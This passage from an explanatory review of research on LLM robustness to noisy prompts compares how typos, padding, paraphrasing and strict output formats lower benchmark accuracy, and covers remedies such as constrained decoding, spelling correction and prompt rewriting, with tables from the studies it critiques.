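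With this much noise, some questions may no longer have the same answers. Three experts checked 35 pairs of clean and noisy questions for each benchmark under the four riskiest perturbations. GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs and rejected five, which gives the 99.8% that Romanou and colleagues report as intact. GPT-5 and the experts agreed on 94% of pairs. Since GPT-5 rejected so few, most of the disagreements were probably pairs that only the experts rejected. If so, the true failure rate under these four perturbations may be several percent, which could explain part of a drop of four or five points.

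### How much accuracy the models lose

The table shows the loss from each group's most harmful perturbation, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
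| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of "about 21%", which refers to the 21.61 points Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on questions with four options. The scoring program therefore probably couldn't read many of its answers, a problem the next section discusses. Qwen3 8B lost even more, 27.34 points, when the prompt in quotation marks included worked examples. Claude lost less than 2 points with quotation marks and did slightly better with extra spaces or line breaks around the prompt.

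Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude's score by 6.49 points. Typos lowered it by 4.28 points overall and by roughly 2% on MMLU. Claude's average loss across all six word-level perturbations was 3.2 points. GPT-5 lost 9.32 points with typos and 5.5 points on average.

The difference between the two commercial models is uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the averages with random selections of the six benchmarks, the 95% intervals overlapped, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also lost a strangely similar amount, between 3.5 and 4.8 points, under many mild changes, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than about 1 point. Something besides the perturbations, such as a difference between runs, may have lowered GPT-5's scores.

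Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and some improved the Llama 3.1 models' scores. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewording may make the questions easier by standardising their language.

More noise generally reduced accuracy further. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as typos increased, while extra spaces and line breaks around the prompt remained mostly harmless. Combining two perturbations could reduce accuracy far more than using one. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the perturbations affected the result.

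Losses were sometimes extreme in tasks that require a written solution. Word-level noise cut Qwen3 32B's score on the HumanEval programming problems from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the noise into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and the programs failed. This is a real failure, but it is hard to judge whether the noise preserved the prompt's meaning, because every character can matter in code. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell only from 53.8% to 49.2% with padding, and it rose to 65.6% when the prompt contained additional material.

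*Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024), an earlier study, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. It compared embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts, before and after adding noise. With an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between clean and noisy versions of learners' essays was 98% with one perturbation and 91% with five. With a Llama 3 model, it was only 50% and 32%.

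But high similarity between two prompts' embeddings does not show that a model's answers are stable. Romanou and colleagues used a Qwen embedding model and found an average similarity of 0.962 between their clean and noisy questions, yet models still scored several points lower on the noisy ones. High similarity can also be misleading when the meaning has changed. Some of Singh and colleagues' perturbations replaced words with their antonyms, and if the embedding barely changes after such a replacement, it does not reflect the new meaning.

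### Rankings and the share of variance

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the exact scores. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This comparison did not include the commercial models.

A ranking can change because just two neighbours swapped places. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, better shows how much the order changed. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94, and three separate swaps lower it to 0.83. The average correlation with the clean ranking was 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, all without worked examples. For spaces around punctuation it was 0.91. Typos thus reshuffled the models about as much as if every model had traded places with a neighbour. Small changes in score can cause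 such swaps when clean scores are close, as they are for the two 70B Llama models, which differ by less than 2 points on average.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also change how models rank against each other, even if it has little effect on average scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) of 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases, in which different wordings of the same instruction changed the models' ranking.

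In the variance split, the prompt accounts for roughly half of the total variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A good model can have a high share even when few of its answers change, because so little else varies, as in the invented example with 98 stable answers. The shares therefore can't be read as the fraction of answers that changed.

The prompt accounts for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and for less on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues see this as a sign that models have become similarly good at MMLU and GPQA, so most of the remaining difference between them comes from sensitivity to noise. Guessing seems at least as plausible an explanation for GPQA, since a model that doesn't know the answer to a graduate-level question probably has a very small margin between the options.

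The score also doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Harsher perturbations would raise it for every model, so it can be used to compare models within Brittlebench, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

### Typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested more realistic typos in twelve languages. Their program, MulTypo, imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard. It replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour, inserts or omits a letter, or swaps two letters that a ten-finger typist would type with different hands. It puts more typos in longer words and never changes a word's first letter. It also leaves numbers unchanged, so that a typo can't alter the arithmetic in a question.

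The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, so at a rate of 10%, a 20-word question has two typos. Zhao and colleagues used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and added typos only to the questions, not the instructions. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Google Gemma 3 families. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

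Accuracy fell as the typo rate rose in all three model families. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the instruction-tuned Qwen models scored over 50% with clean text and around 45% at a typo rate of 10%. The same typo rate barely changed their accuracy on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos reduce accuracy more on reasoning tasks than on inference tasks such as XNLI.

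In percentage points that is true, but the comparison favours XNLI because guessing scores about 33% on its three-choice questions and almost nothing on MGSM. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% reduced the XNLI score from 55.8% to 43.2% and the MGSM score from 53.8% to 38.8%. After subtracting the 33% that guessing would earn on XNLI, the model lost over half of its XNLI score and only 28% of its MGSM score. The reasoning task is clearly more fragile at light typo rates, where the XNLI score barely changes. At heavy rates, which task is more fragile depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the score above guessing.

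Results were similar on AIME, an American mathematics competition with harder problems than MGSM. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models generally declined as the typo rate rose, with larger losses in Russian and Bengali than in English, German and French.

Across all tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the Gemma models' score by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while their English score rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of training data and to how familiar the script is. The Qwen models, however, lost more in English (5.6%) than in French (3.3%) or Russian (4.7%).

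Adding up to three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the loss from typos stayed about the same. Zhu and colleagues had found that examples reduced the loss, with an average PDR of 21% for prompts with examples and 33% to 34% for prompts without. The location of the noise can explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues damaged the instruction, and examples can show a model what the task is even when the instruction is hard to read, but they can't restore a damaged question.

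### Model size and reasoning

Larger models usually tolerate noise somewhat better. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level loss fell from 9.3 points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 7.5 in the largest, and from 9.4 to 7.1 between the small and large Llama 3.1. Zhao and colleagues measured the relative loss at a typo rate of 10%:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
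| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The trend is clear in two families and absent in the third. Larger models also aren't reliably less sensitive to padding, since quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score more than twice as much as Qwen3 4B's. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to help either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the tuned models scored higher than the base models but often lost at least as many points to typos.

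Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might help the model notice a typo and work out what the user meant. It is the only remedy at answering time that Romanou and colleagues tested. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 clean questions and questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces.

| | Clean questions | Noisy questions | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
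| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Chain of thought reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. (The paper gives 17%, apparently because it divides by the smaller drop.) The effect is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Claude's scores here are much higher than its 78.6% in the main results, and the losses are smaller. This may be partly because this analysis left out every question where the scoring program could not extract an answer. It also seems to pool all questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. If leaving out those questions contributed to the difference, some of the accuracy Claude lost in the main results was due to answers the program could not read rather than wrong answers.

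Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the quality of Claude's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 100. Noise lowered the rating by 2 to 3 points, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to be rated higher. They conclude that reasoning protects a model only when the noise leaves the reasoning intact. They may be right, but GPT-5 saw the correct answer while rating, so it could easily have rated reasoning lower because it led to a different answer.

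A small test on word problems suggests that chain of thought can leave a much larger gap. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered the score to 70%. On the other three benchmarks, chain of thought had no consistent advantage over answering directly.

Evidence on models released in 2026 is still limited. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also tests GPT-5.4, with its built-in reasoning either off or set to high, but on only 100 questions per dataset. For a model that scores about 90%, the margin of error on 100 questions is around 6 points either way. A test of that size can detect a large drop in accuracy but could easily miss a drop of 2 or 4 points like Claude's.

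### Artificial and real noise

Artificial noise contains fairly realistic kinds of errors, but probably not a realistic number of them. Programs like MulTypo draw on research into how people type and misspell. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) likewise bases its artificial errors on a study of English spelling, which found that second-language writers make more errors than native speakers, but of similar kinds.

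Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether the typos in a sentence looked natural. In English, people judged an average of 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo natural, but fewer than 5 of 15 from a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic. People found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, so results at typo rates of 40% and 70% are weak evidence about ordinary users. The same is true of results from Brittlebench, where about half of all words contain a typo.

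Real typos are available from Wikipedia, where the edit history shows each misspelling next to its correction. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected 9,370 typos in English, 8,200 in Spanish and about 15,000 each in German and French, from 320,000 pages. Zhao and colleagues put typos from this collection into their own test questions and compared the effect on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. These are its scores on MGSM:

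| Typo rate | Random typos | MulTypo | Wikipedia typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

At the lowest typo rate, MulTypo and the Wikipedia typos had almost the same effect, and random typos did more harm. At higher rates, the Wikipedia typos did far more harm than MulTypo. MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of Zhao and colleagues' 15 comparisons across tasks and typo rates, although they write that its effect generally lies between the other two. The Wikipedia collection also includes some words replaced by others with different meanings, which may be why it did more harm.

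Wikipedia can show which mistakes people make, but not how often they make them when writing to a chatbot. A count of typos in logs of real prompts would show that, but none of these studies provides one. Some noise that researchers describe as typical of users is machine-generated. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), for example, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write its "low-quality" prompts, with typos and irregular spacing.

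One study of real prompts suggests that missing information may matter more than typos. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) examined students' requests for short programs. In two rounds of the exercise, 675 and 821 students wrote at least one first prompt that produced incorrect code. The most common faults were omissions, such as not saying what the function should return or what its arguments were called. Even a model unaffected by typos would have had to guess these details. However, the study classified missing information and did not count typos, so it can't show that spelling was harmless.

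## What strict output formats add to the problem

Many prompts specify the form of the answer as well as its content. The grammar instruction discussed earlier allows only two replies, "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable". A person would understand "The sentence is fine", but an exact-match grader, which compares the reply with the expected label character by character, gives it no credit. Noise can therefore lower a score even when the model judges the sentence correctly, because the model may not give its answer in the required form.

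JSON and XML, two text formats that programs use to exchange data, are even stricter. A JSON reply to the grammar question might be {"label": "Acceptable"}. If the model leaves out a quotation mark or writes "Here is the answer:" in front, a standard parser reports an error and returns nothing. In XML, every opening tag needs a closing tag with the same name, so one misspelt tag makes the whole document invalid. Valid JSON can fail too, for example if the model copies a typo from the prompt and calls the field "lable" while the program looks for "label".

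### Unreadable replies and wrong answers

There are two different failures here. Either the grader cannot extract an answer from the reply (an unusable format), or it extracts one and the answer is wrong. If R means that the reply is readable and C that the answer is correct, then:

measured accuracy = P(R) × P(C | R)

An invented example shows how much the split can matter.

| Prompt | Readable replies | Correct among readable replies | Measured accuracy |
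|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Noisy | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Accuracy falls by about nine points. If only the format had suffered, accuracy would have fallen to 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.75, so about one of the nine points reflects a loss of understanding. Someone who saw only the two accuracies might well conclude that the noise had made the model worse at grammar.

The split has a weakness because P(C | R) covers only the readable replies. If noise makes replies unreadable mainly on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier, and the loss of understanding could be larger than a figure of 0.84 indicates. Romanou and colleagues' test of chain of thought could have this problem because it left out questions with unreadable answers.

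### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to help write twelve templates per benchmark, which differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the reply.

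They compared conventional scoring rules with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the tested model assigns the highest probability, without using a written reply.

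On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart, so 1.7 is probably what it should say.)

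The ranking of the models became more stable as well. These are the average Spearman correlations between the rankings that different templates produced:

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is the exception. Its conventional scorer, which uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, was as stable as the judge, so rigid scoring can be fixed without a language model.

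The older Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same pattern, so the results are not due to recent models having outgrown the problem. With the judge, its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

This is strong evidence against log-likelihood scoring, but weaker evidence about models that write unreadable replies. With the worst template, accuracy was 25%, no better than guessing, so the scoring captured almost none of Gemma 2's knowledge. Some templates specify a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]", while others end with "Response:". If the scorer looks up the probability of a bare letter where the model would begin with "I", it is comparing unlikely continuations. This probably accounts for a large part of the 65-point range, and the model hasn't broken any format, since it doesn't write a reply under this scoring method.

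Stable totals can also hide unstable answers, as in the invented example with four questions in the previous section. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, with one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, the answer was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%. With twelve templates, even a low rate of change per template could produce the 27%. Still, these judgements didn't involve a parser, so a parser can't have caused the changes.

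The study also didn't test prompts with typos or stray text. It shows that rigid scoring can inflate measured sensitivity to reworded templates. The same could happen with this kind of noise, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

A similar dispute exists about tool calling, in which a model writes a function's name and parameter values and a program runs the function. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a Llama model reword 200 requests from a standard benchmark without changing their meaning. Nine models lost between 8% and 19% of their accuracy. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were parameter values that didn't match the benchmark's list of accepted answers.

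In their example, a request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" became a request for the humidity in "Miami,FL". The models filled in "Miami, FL" as the location, but the benchmark accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". A model that understood the request perfectly would have failed in the same way, so Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the performance loss to the evaluation.

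### When a program reads the reply

One reply to the artefact argument is that real applications also reject answers over their format. If a real weather service accepts "Miami, FL", the benchmark was wrong to reject it. If the service accepts only "Miami, Florida", the user gets no forecast, even though the model interpreted the question correctly.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) cites a bug report about LlamaIndex, a software framework for building applications on language models. A typo turned "occera_information" into "occrra_information", the model copied the misspelling into its tool call, and the program crashed because no tool had that name. A human reader or a judge model would have recognized the intended tool immediately.

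A tolerant judge measures whether the model's answer is right, whatever its format. A strict parser counts only the correct answers that an application could read, provided the parser is as strict as the application. An application that used a judge would need a second model call for every reply, and the results would also depend on which model was the judge. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers, but only 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

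### Restricting the permitted tokens

Another approach is to stop the model from writing anything the parser can't read. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, do this for multiple-choice questions. Their method takes a set A of permitted tokens, such as the option letters, and subtracts a penalty γ from the probability of every other token:

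score_i = p_i if token i is in A, and p_i − γ if it is not

The full method also divides the scores by a temperature, which doesn't change their order, and adds them up over several steps. It then returns the token with the highest total.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.25 and "A" 0.10. Greedy decoding would choose "The". A penalty of 0.4 lowers the score of "The" to 0.20, so "B" is chosen instead. But if a typo had swapped the probabilities of "A" and "B", the same penalty would produce "A". The restriction removes the unreadable reply but doesn't change the order of the permitted answers, so it can't correct a wrong choice.

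The method pushes P(R) towards 1. In the earlier example, this would raise accuracy on noisy prompts from 0.74 to about 0.84 if the unreadable replies contained correct answers as often as the readable ones.

Yao and colleagues tested four small open models with irregular spacing in the prompt, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 62.1% to 34.3%. Restricting the output tokens and adding an instruction that names the permitted answers raised the score to 56.1%, recovering 78% of the loss. Gemma 3 1B fell from 43.0% to 0% and recovered to over 40%. The score of 0% suggests a format failure, because a model that had lost its knowledge but still picked letters would get some questions right by chance.

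The penalty has to be large if the model is nearly certain of a forbidden token. At a penalty of 1, no forbidden token can score higher than a permitted one, because probabilities never exceed 1. Gemma 3 1B improved most at that setting.

Neither remedy was enough alone. On MMLU, restricting the tokens without the extra instruction helped only marginally, probably because it forces the model to output a letter when it was about to write something else. The relative probabilities of the letters at that point may be a poor guide to its answer. The calculation is then close to log-likelihood scoring and shares the sensitivity to templates that Hua and colleagues found in that method. The instruction presumably helps by making a letter the natural next token.

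The method suits answers that consist of one token from a known list. For JSON, the permitted set would have to change with every token, so that a colon follows a field name and a closing brace comes only where the object can end. Such a decoder can guarantee valid JSON but not a correct answer, since {"label": "Unacceptable"} is valid even when the sentence is acceptable. It also removes a warning sign, because a program can detect an unreadable reply and request another, but would accept a wrong answer in valid JSON.

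### Noise in the format instruction

The format instruction is part of the prompt, so it can also contain noise. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided prompts into a role, a directive (the main instruction), additional information, output formatting and examples. They then perturbed one part at a time, on four datasets and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The table shows the average percentage of perturbed prompts that they counted as successful attacks.

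| Part perturbed | Special characters | Synonyms | Words deleted | Sentences rewritten | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.4 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| Output formatting | 52.8 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Control | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 |

Damaging the output-format part of the prompt, or even deleting it, did no more harm than the control condition, in which the perturbations left the meaningful parts of the prompt alone. The high attack success rates in the control condition suggest that many of the "successful attacks" were tasks the models would have failed anyway.

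However, the way the study counts failures mostly ignores format. On the medical questions and the password-strength task, an attack succeeded only if the correct answer no longer appeared anywhere in the output, so a model that should have written "yes" still passed if it wrote a paragraph containing "yes". For the programming tasks, GPT-4o judged the code. The results therefore suggest that a damaged format instruction rarely stops a model from finding the answer. They don't show whether a parser could have read the reply, and a model is unlikely to produce JSON if its prompt no longer mentions it.

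Some format noise also changes the requested output, as when the label "Acceptable" becomes "Acceptabe". Benchmarks whose prompts require only a label are particularly vulnerable to this.

### Tool calls from noisy requests

Zhou and colleagues found that typos did surprisingly little damage to tool calls, even though a call needs an exact tool name, the right parameter names and values of the right type. They tested 21 models, most of them open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on 199 clean tasks and on versions with 22 kinds of perturbation. Typos in the request and paraphrases of the request or the tool descriptions together lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. Misleading information about the tools lowered scores by about 40 points, and errors while a tool was running lowered them by about 30.

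The study used so few tasks that the margin of error on each model's loss from typos is around 7 points. Still, all 21 losses were small, which supports the result. The scoring program also allowed some variation in format, so it may have accepted calls that a stricter application would reject. The LlamaIndex crash shows what can happen when the dispatcher is stricter.

Good documentation seems to make models less sensitive to badly worded prompts. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line security tools, rewrote requests to include grammatical errors, missing verbs and wrong words. These errors lowered scores more than paraphrase or casual language did, especially when the models received no guidance about the tools. With the full documentation in the prompt, the average loss was only 1.07 points.

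Vague or contradictory requests do more harm, mostly by leading the model to choose the wrong tool. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean requests to 77.3% on requests that were indirect, incomplete, distracting or self-contradictory. The researchers traced each failure to its first error, which was choosing the wrong tool in 89.9% of cases. Calls that violated the required format were rare.

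Nearly all of the loss in the invented example came from unreadable replies, but here most of the failed calls were well formed, so a stricter decoder would have changed little. Some of the requests may also have been too unclear for anyone to pick the right tool with confidence, so the models may not be responsible for all of the loss.

Requests of this kind are probably common. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) derived its categories of user noise from large logs of people working with agents. The categories, which do not include misspelling, are ambiguous instructions, contradictions, irrelevant information, changes of topic, and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge.

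## Rewriting the prompt before the model answers

The most obvious remedy for a flawed prompt is to correct it before it reaches the model that answers. Prompt rewriting does this with a spelling checker, a grammar checker or another call to a language model. Changing "occrra_information" back to "occera_information" would have prevented the LlamaIndex crash.

Rewriting can aim to repair a prompt or to optimise it. Repair is meant to restore the text the user intended, so the ideal repair of "Decmde if the grammar is acceptable" changes one letter. Optimisation is a search for the wording that scores highest, even if nobody would have written it. An optimised prompt may score better on clean text as well as noisy text, so a higher score after optimisation doesn't show that noise does less harm.

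### Spelling and grammar checkers

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested pyspellchecker, a free program that corrects each word as follows:

1. It looks the word up in a dictionary.
2. If the word is missing, it lists the dictionary words that are at most two edits away, where an edit inserts, deletes or changes a letter.
3. It picks the candidate that is most common in a large collection of English text.

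The answering model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. SingleEq and MultiArith contain school arithmetic problems. The last column shows results for Mu and colleagues' own method, Robustness of Prompting (RoP), which uses a language model as the corrector.

| Noise | Questions | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Spelling checker (%) | RoP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | SingleEq | 95.7 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
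| Wrong or shuffled letters | MultiArith | 90.5 | 87.0 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| Wrong or shuffled letters | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Lookalike symbols | SingleEq | 95.7 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 |
| Lookalike symbols | MultiArith | 90.5 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Lookalike symbols | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 74.9 |

The spelling checker helped in five of the six cases and did harm in the first. Mu and colleagues attribute the harm to the checker not using context, so it can replace a word the problem needs with an unrelated one. Names are especially at risk. "Occera", for example, is two edits away from both "soccer" and "opera".

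A spelling checker also misses any mistake that is a real word, such as "bee" for "be" or "form" for "from". Grammar checkers can catch some of these because they use the rest of the sentence. Many older ones choose from a fixed set of edits, which limits the errors they can correct. But they tend to make few unnecessary changes (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*).

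### A language model as the corrector

RoP combines repair with optimisation:

1. GPT-4o adds noise to some training questions, which produces pairs of noisy and clean versions.
2. It receives some of these pairs and writes an instruction that would turn the noisy versions into the clean ones.
3. A language model applies this instruction to each new question.
4. From corrected training questions and their answers, GPT-4o writes another instruction, this time for solving the problems.
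5. The answering model receives the solving instruction, some corrected examples and the corrected question.

The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. With clean questions and a plain prompt, accuracy was 84.3%. In the chain-of-thought column, the prompt contained examples of step-by-step reasoning, but nothing corrected the question.

| Noise | Plain prompt (%) | Chain of thought (%) | RoP (%) |
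|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Lookalike symbols | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words replaced by homophones | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

RoP scored highest for every kind of noise, but chain of thought came within three points of it in the first four rows. So much of RoP's advantage over the plain prompt may come from better instructions and examples. RoP had a large lead only when the noise was irrelevant sentences, presumably because the corrector deleted them.

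Mu and colleagues also tested the correction step alone on three of the datasets. With wrong letters, it recovered 85% of the lost accuracy on SingleEq and 71% on GSM8K, but only 19% on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. With homophones, the shares were 28%, 73% and 16%. A single prompt that told the model to correct the question and answer it in the same reply did worse than no correction in four of these six cases. At least for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a separate correction step seems to work better. (In a variant called self-denoising, the answering model repairs its own instruction in a separate step. A later section covers its results.)

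These results probably overstate how well RoP would work in practice, because it used a different correction instruction for each kind of noise. The instruction for irrelevant sentences, for instance, was to remove details that don't affect the calculation. In a real application, there is no way to know in advance what is wrong with the next message, if anything, and a corrector with that instruction might delete a number needed to answer a clean question.

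Noise also lowers the accuracy of stronger models less, so there is less to repair. Mu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, on the AQUA problems. With the plain prompt, the models averaged 82.8% on clean questions. The first four kinds of noise lowered this by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, and irrelevant sentences lowered it by 5.4. With RoP, accuracy on noisy questions was between 79.9% and 84.4%, and for two kinds of noise it was above 82.8%. Repair alone shouldn't raise accuracy above the clean level, so either the solving instruction helped or the difference was due to chance, as there were only 254 questions.

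### Searching for a better fixed instruction

A developer can correct an application's template once, check the result by hand and reuse it many times. But each user message is new, so it has to be corrected separately after it arrives.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, took advantage of this difference. Their method, which appears in later work as BAT or BATprompt and which their paper now calls Pseudo Gradient Optimization (PGO), leaves the user's noisy text alone. It searches for a fixed instruction with which the model can handle that text:

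1. GPT-3.5-Turbo alters some examples so that the model does worse on them, while keeping them similar to the originals.
2. It describes how the altered texts differ from the originals.
3. It uses this description to write an improved instruction, and then rephrases that instruction to produce more candidates.
4. The method keeps the candidate with the best score and repeats the process, five times in all.

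Like a gradient in training, the description in step 2 indicates the direction in which to change something. The method uses no actual gradient, so it works with models whose parameters are secret.

On noisy versions of six classification datasets, PGO's instructions were slightly better than hand-written ones. The paper reports an average accuracy of 73.2% for PGO and 72.9% for the hand-written instructions, but PGO's twelve individual results average 74.3%, so the gain was about 1.4 points. The gain was larger on summaries, where PGO scored 21 to 22 on ROUGE-1, a measure of the words a summary shares with a reference summary, compared with 15 for the hand-written instruction.

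However, the search seems to have found better instructions in general, not instructions that protect against noise. Shi and colleagues tested three datasets with GPT-4o-mini on both clean and noisy text:

| Dataset | Instruction | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | hand-written | 86.3 | 83.0 | 3.3 |
| CR | PGO | 86.8 | 83.5 | 3.3 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | hand-written | 41.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 |
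| SST-5 | PGO | 44.5 | 42.5 | 2.0 |
| TREC (types of question) | hand-written | 63.3 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| TREC | PGO | 65.3 | 61.1 | 4.2 |

PGO's instructions scored higher on all three datasets, with both clean and noisy text, but they didn't reduce the accuracy drop on any of them. PGO is therefore an example of optimisation, even though Shi and colleagues designed it for robustness.

A search can also produce an instruction that misstates the task. EvoPrompt, an earlier method, produced an instruction for TREC that left out some categories and confused the questions with the labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1.5% with it. A developer who read the instruction before using it would probably notice the problem, which is another advantage of rewriting a fixed text.

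### Rewriting the prompts of real users

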